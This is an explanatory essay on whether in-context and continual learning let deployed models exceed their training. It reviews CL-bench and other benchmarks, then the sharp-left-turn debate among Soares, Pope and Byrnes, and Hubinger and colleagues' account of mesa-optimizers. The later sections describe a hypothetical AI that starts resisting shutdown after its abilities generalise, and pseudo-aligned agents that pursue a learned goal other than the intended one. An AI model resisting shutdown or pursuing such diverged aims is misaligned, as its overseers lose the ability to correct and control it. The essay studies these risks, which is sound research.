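The leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* covers 12 systems and 301 tasks in six sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 using plain in-context learning ranks first, with an average reward of 0.196. GPT-5.4 with the same method scores 0.189, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in the coding agent Claude Code scores 0.185. The more elaborate agent therefore did no better than plain in-context learning, though the differences are small and newer models have since replaced these models.

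ARC-AGI-3 places models in unfamiliar games without instructions. Its designers avoid cultural knowledge that a model could rely on, and a player has to apply what it learns on one level to the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines the recorded actions and reasoning from every public game the two models played. Such records can help show whether a model explored badly, because it never tried the relevant action, or failed to learn from its context, because it saw the result and drew the wrong conclusion.

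### Better learners or more familiar tests?

Tasks with new material can still require familiar skills. Dou and colleagues point out that CL-bench supplies new knowledge but relies on the model's existing ability to reason with it. An invented legal code contains new laws, but pretraining text includes many examples of applying laws to cases. In terms of the four grades of novelty, many of these tasks probably combine familiar skills with new content rather than belonging to new families of tasks.

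Wu and colleagues tried to improve models' ability to learn from new material directly. They collected 3,515 public documents and had a language model rewrite them with different names and numbers, because models may already know the originals. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored almost zero once the researchers had altered the standard.

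They kept a question only if a stronger "teacher" model met at least 60% of its requirements with the document, at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 points. This left 9,625 examples. Training on the teacher's reasoning and answers raised the CL-bench score of a model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each requirement met, raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the teacher's own score.

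Wu and colleagues argue that the model learned a general way of reasoning about documents. Their best evidence is that its score on tasks with fictional contexts rose from 17.5% to 32.9%, even though it had trained on altered public documents. Its score on tasks about public documents rose less, from 9.0% to 14.1%. The model also improved on tests of following instructions and solving visual puzzles.

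However, the training material covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subcategories. Its questions came with lists of requirements similar to the benchmark's, and the judge used the benchmark's own instructions during reinforcement learning. A model that has practiced on altered game manuals has already learned how tasks about an invented board game work, even if the game itself is new. The gains on other tests could also come from imitating a much larger teacher's reasoning, regardless of what the documents contained.

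Two models can score about the same on one test of learning from context and differ on another, which is a further reason for caution. A second version of the model was trained with a different teacher. Reinforcement learning raised its CL-bench score from 19.8% to 24.5%, but its CL-bench Life score fell from 10.4% to 9.1%. The first version scored 24.6% on CL-bench and 13.8% on CL-bench Life. Reinforcement learning also made the first version's typical answer about 70% longer, which gives a model more chances to meet a requirement, and led to somewhat more failures on requirements not to make things up.

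CL-bench has been public since February 2026, so later models may have been trained on its tasks or similar ones. Testing each new model without the contexts would reveal memorized answers, but not training on similar tasks.

To find out why a model fails, researchers could write several versions of each task and change one thing at a time:

- A short version would contain only the passages that the answer needs. Success on this version would point to trouble with long inputs.
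- An explicit version would list every requirement in the request. Success would mean that the model had overlooked requirements.
- A familiar version would keep the length, structure and requirements but replace the new knowledge with facts the model already knows. Success would point to trouble with learning new material.

If the model also fails the familiar version of the task, the problem may be its reasoning or its ability to follow instructions. Reporting both the share of tasks solved and the share of requirements met would distinguish near misses from complete failures.

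To find out why scores rise, researchers need to control training. They could train three copies of one model for equal amounts with the same teacher. The first copy would train on altered documents of many kinds, including game manuals, the second on the same kinds except game manuals, and the third on ordinary questions that need no document. All three would then play newly invented games from written rules.

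If the copy that never practiced on game manuals improved as much as the one that did, and both beat the third copy, the training would have produced a more general learner. If only the copy that practiced on game manuals improved, the training would only have made more tasks familiar. Wu and colleagues left two subcategories out of their training data, which allows a smaller version of this test, because a general improvement should also appear on those subcategories.

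## Does a trained origin limit what deployed models can gain from context?

Developers choose what a model is trained on, but after release its context fills with material from users, documents and the model's own notes. If training limits what a model can learn from that material, a deployed model should be easier to predict. But some AI safety researchers think an AI system could one day learn far more than its training prepared it for, and they often cite human evolution as a precedent.

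### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point start to perform very well far outside its training distribution, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its *alignment*, the tendency to do what its developers intended, to break down at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

His main analogy is natural selection, which favored apes that left more descendants. It did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire rather than an explicit wish to spread their genes. These drives worked well enough until humans acquired abilities that selection had never directly favored, which let them fly to the Moon and invent condoms.

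Soares expects abilities to carry over to new situations because many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He sees nothing comparable that would pull a system's aims toward what its developers want, so he calls the aim a "free parameter". In his example, a developer successfully trains a system to let its operators remove it from video games. After the sharp left turn, its skills still work in new settings, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown.

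Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes the argument in terms of two learning processes. Evolution, a slow outer process, built a much faster inner one, the learning each human does in a lifetime. Gradient descent might likewise build an inner process that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. In-context learning is an obvious candidate, since gradient descent has already produced it and it works within a single prompt. But Soares doesn't mention it, and he names recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, as only one possible route to the turn.

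### Pope on why human learning outran evolution

Pope accepts that human abilities grew very quickly, but he attributes this to a peculiarity of evolution. In his account, what other animals learn is lost when they die, and they pass on information only through their genes, while humans also pass on knowledge through culture. A brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

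To repeat this, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose goals ignore human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, partly because it would be a very inefficient way to gain capabilities. Developers already spend most of their computation on training one large model, which keeps what it learns. He concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect sudden jumps in generality unless the training data expand as well. He still thinks progress could be fast if AI systems speed up AI research or seek out new training data.

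The essay won first prize in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that Pope claims only that evolution supports neither side. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that he misrepresents evolutionary history. The objection matters because his argument depends on having found the full cause of the human jump.

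Pope doesn't mention in-context learning either, but one can extend his reasoning to it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that everything a model learns in context vanishes when the conversation ends. In that respect the model resembles an animal without culture, and notes that it saves for later conversations could serve as culture. If a million copies of a model each read 100,000 tokens a day, then every 100 days they would read 10 trillion tokens, about as much as a large pretraining run, and without notes they would keep nothing from it.

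Pope's argument that AI has no huge untapped reserve of learning is about how developers use computation for training, so it doesn't rule out such a reserve in deployment. That reserve may still be small, because much of what deployed models read would be repetitive, and notes help a model only if it can learn from them in context.

### Byrnes on open-ended learning

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope left out part of what makes human knowledge grow. People need to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them, but in Byrnes's view Pope discusses only the sharing.

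Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics although they received no new data. AI systems can improve in a similar way at chess, where a simulator shows who won, or at formal proofs, where a proof checker finds errors. But mathematicians made progress for centuries without proof checkers, by judging whether ideas made sense and fitted together. Byrnes thinks that an AI with this kind of judgment in every field could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge. It would also keep discovering options that its training never covered, and it might not stay aligned once it found them.

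In his one brief remark about learning from context, Byrnes says that the AI models available in January 2025 could accumulate new knowledge only during training or within a context window, and he considers the context window "far more limited than weight updates". So he doesn't predict that in-context learning will cause a sharp left turn. He expects the danger to come from future systems that can select and accumulate ideas without a clear limit, though he says unreleased models might already have been starting to do this.

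### The argument for reassurance

The experiments on small networks suggest a more optimistic argument. Nobody in this debate has put it together in full, but a reconstruction has five steps:

1. Training gives a model its way of using context. Chan, Singh and their colleagues support this with experiments in which changes to the training data made in-context learning appear, fade or last.
2. This way of using context works only on tasks that the training data cover. Yadlowsky and colleagues come closest to this claim, although they left open whether it holds for language models.
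3. Whatever a deployed model gains from its context therefore stays within what training has shaped.
4. Developers can examine what training has shaped, by studying the data and testing the model.
5. So context can't give a deployed model a major new ability that its developers had no way to foresee.

Authors have argued for only the first two steps. Someone would have to add the others to reach the reassuring conclusion. Pope's claim about jumps in generality resembles step 5, but he doesn't base it on in-context learning.

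Step 1 is the best supported. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that models rely on their prior knowledge and the examples they receive. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Claude ignored a saved note about apples when it was irrelevant to the conversation, but Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. Both models could read the note, so they had probably learned different habits for using notes.

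### A trained method can still be general

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because where a method came from doesn't determine how widely it works. Children learn long division from a few dozen examples and can then divide numbers nobody has written down. Transformers trained on a wide range of linear functions could likewise learn functions outside that range, and induction heads work on random tokens.

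A defender of step 2 can reply that every general method found so far has failed on some tasks. For instance, training on a million linear functions did not help a transformer with sums of squares. This is a good reply, but it supports the weaker premise that a model can learn a task from context if the method it acquired gives the right answers for it, whether or not the training data covered the task. That premise is less reassuring, because developers can't tell where a method will work just by reading the training data.

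The word "bounded" can also refer to limits of three different kinds:

| Kind of limit | Example | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the model recognizes | A predictor trained on two coins never learns a third bias | Training on more tasks, or clearer examples if the model already knows the task |
| The learning rule | A transformer that fits only linear functions can't fit sums of squares | Training that produces another rule, or a prompt that splits the task into familiar steps |
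| Information and computation | Five examples can't determine eight coefficients | More examples, longer contexts or more written reasoning |

Developers can rely least on limits that come from a lack of information or computation, because users can often overcome them without changing the weights. Results from a test with a short prompt and little time to reason may be a poor guide to what the same model can do with a long prompt and much more time.

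A fixed learning rule can also take in an unlimited amount of new information. The ideal predictor for coins can learn the bias of any coin without changing its formula. Language models can likewise gain knowledge from text in the prompt. On CL-bench, a model could do almost none of the tasks without the documents but a substantial share with them. A model may therefore still be able to follow a dangerous procedure that a user pastes into the prompt, even if the developer removed that procedure from the training text.

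The best reply is that a model can have information in its context and still be unable to use it. The models tested on CL-bench failed most of the tasks even with the documents in their context.

### Could a model learn linear algebra from a textbook?

Byrnes takes this reply much further in the discussion of a later post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He imagines training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks, because he thinks real understanding has to be in the weights.

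His main reason is that the concepts build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding matrix multiplication. A transformer runs through its layers only once for each token, so the number of layers limits how many new concepts it can build on top of one another. The model then starts again with the same weights for the next token.

Another participant says that a transformer's depth limits how many steps of gradient descent it can carry out in one pass, however long the context is. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, for example, each layer performs one step. In the doubling example, where each step halves the error, ten layers would reduce it about a thousandfold, and a longer prompt would add no steps.

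Another participant replies that a model can write down what it has worked out, so that its lowest layer can then read a conclusion that took all the layers to reach. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to write explanations that it can easily use. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, and that a model that doesn't understand matrices won't understand its own notes about them.

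The evidence suggests that writing down intermediate results helps models carry out new procedures. Transformers that failed on new parity tasks succeeded once the examples included these results. But using the note "the parity so far is 1" requires no new concept, unlike using a note about eigenvectors. Byrnes's argument is therefore most plausible for long chains of unfamiliar concepts, and we don't yet know how long a chain a fixed model can handle.

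Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. A cheaper version could use an invented branch of mathematics in which each definition depends on the one before. Researchers would measure how accuracy falls as the chain of definitions gets longer, with and without written reasoning. If written reasoning lets a model handle much longer chains, Byrnes's limit matters less in practice. If accuracy collapses at about the same length either way, he is probably right.

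Byrnes also doubts that a model can pick up an open-ended learning rule by imitating another learner. Some researchers have trained transformers on records of a reinforcement learning agent improving, hoping that the transformers would learn how to improve. Byrnes objects that they may learn only the good strategy the agent eventually found. Similarly, someone who watches a friend discover how to beat a video game opponent can then win quickly without having become better at discovering strategies.

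He suggests ending the records before the agent stops improving. If the transformer then beat everything in its training data, it would have learned more than the agent's strategy. A participant offered a published graph as evidence of this but later agreed that the graph didn't show it. The participant also cited systems that had learned new kinds of control task from context, so the dispute is about how far such learning can go.

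Even if Byrnes is right, the limit may not matter for every risk. The participant who defended written notes argues that a model might automate AI research without learning anything as deep as a new field of mathematics, because its training already covers the relevant subjects. Two other sources make claims that don't require unlimited learning either. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (2025) defends using the context to learn and retain a series of tasks, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that saved notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

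### Combinations of trained parts

A separate weakness of step 3 is that a model could do something new by combining parts that all come from training. With 1,000 skills, there are $10^{15}$ possible sequences of five, far more than any developer could test. In the parity experiments, the model only needed the context to identify which trained parts to combine. So a gain from context can stay "within what training has shaped" and still surprise the developers.

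One possible reply is that long combinations of steps are fragile. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. The parity models also failed when a familiar position appeared in an unfamiliar place in the sequence. But this fragility offers less protection as models become more reliable, and a model that can check a step and try again may complete sequences it would rarely get right in one attempt.

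### What developers can examine

Step 4 assumes that developers can find out what training has shaped. They can't list the tasks in a body of text, but they can still test the model. Pope similarly thinks researchers can study his fast-progress scenarios in advance through experiments on current systems.

Tests give limited guarantees about how a deployed model will behave. If a model behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen contexts, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 contexts of the same kind. At that rate, a million conversations a day could still include 1,000 failures. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of context, such as one containing months of the model's own notes.

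Fixed weights make incidents easier to investigate. A developer who has the full context can run the same model on it again, change one sentence and see whether the behavior changes. This is harder if the weights change during use. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2026), warns that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single static model and don't suit agents that keep learning. Saved notes create a milder version of the problem she describes, because they can change a system's behavior from week to week even when its weights stay the same.

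### Limited abilities and the wrong aims

Even if all five steps held, we could infer little from them about what a model uses its abilities for. A system with narrow limits can still do harm within them, and Soares's "free parameter" refers to aims, not abilities. The argument's defenders can reply that limits on ability restrict how much harm a system can do, and that training may shape aims as reliably as it shapes abilities. Pope argues that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Byrnes doubts that this is enough once a system keeps creating situations unlike any in its training.

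Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) provide the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is the *base optimizer*. If the network it trains is also an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective, the *mesa-objective*, may differ from the training objective.

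In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would behave identically in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent would skillfully pursue the red objects instead of the doors. They call this *pseudo-alignment*.

They also give a simple model of when training favors an inner optimizer. Suppose an environment has $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has $P$ units of optimization to spend. Building an inner optimizer that contributes $x$ units in every situation costs $f(x)$, and the rest goes into tuning policies, divided among the situations. The best choice is

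$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

As $N$ grows, direct tuning spreads more thinly, but the inner optimizer remains just as useful in each situation. The following values assume, for illustration, that $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$:

| Situations ($N$) | Best $x$ | Optimization per situation with an inner optimizer | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
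| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they note that the computation available to the network limits $x$. The model nevertheless predicted a pattern later seen in the regression experiments, where networks memorized their training tasks when there were few and learned a general method when there were many.

One can read those experiments as reassuring, because the inner method appeared under conditions that researchers could measure and change. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training systems on restricted tasks to make mesa-optimizers less likely. But developers of general-purpose language models train them broadly because they want them to handle as many tasks as possible. For those models, the same results are a warning that varied training can produce learning procedures that nobody designed. Restricting the tasks might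 not always help, either. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training strongly favors short programs, even a single complicated maze could produce a network that can solve every maze, because a general search method may take less space than a list of turns.

In-context learning is better evidence that models learn procedures for learning than that they learn goals. A transformer that performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt is arguably an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but its objective is only to fit those examples, and that objective lasts no longer than the prompt. A predictor that averages over known tasks may not perform any search. Good few-shot scores can't distinguish these cases, because whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure.

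The flipped-label experiments are a closer parallel to the red doors. In training, following the context and using the stored label gave the same answers, so a developer who checked only performance on the training distribution would have missed the network's switch from one rule to the other. However, these were rules for labelling images, not goals.
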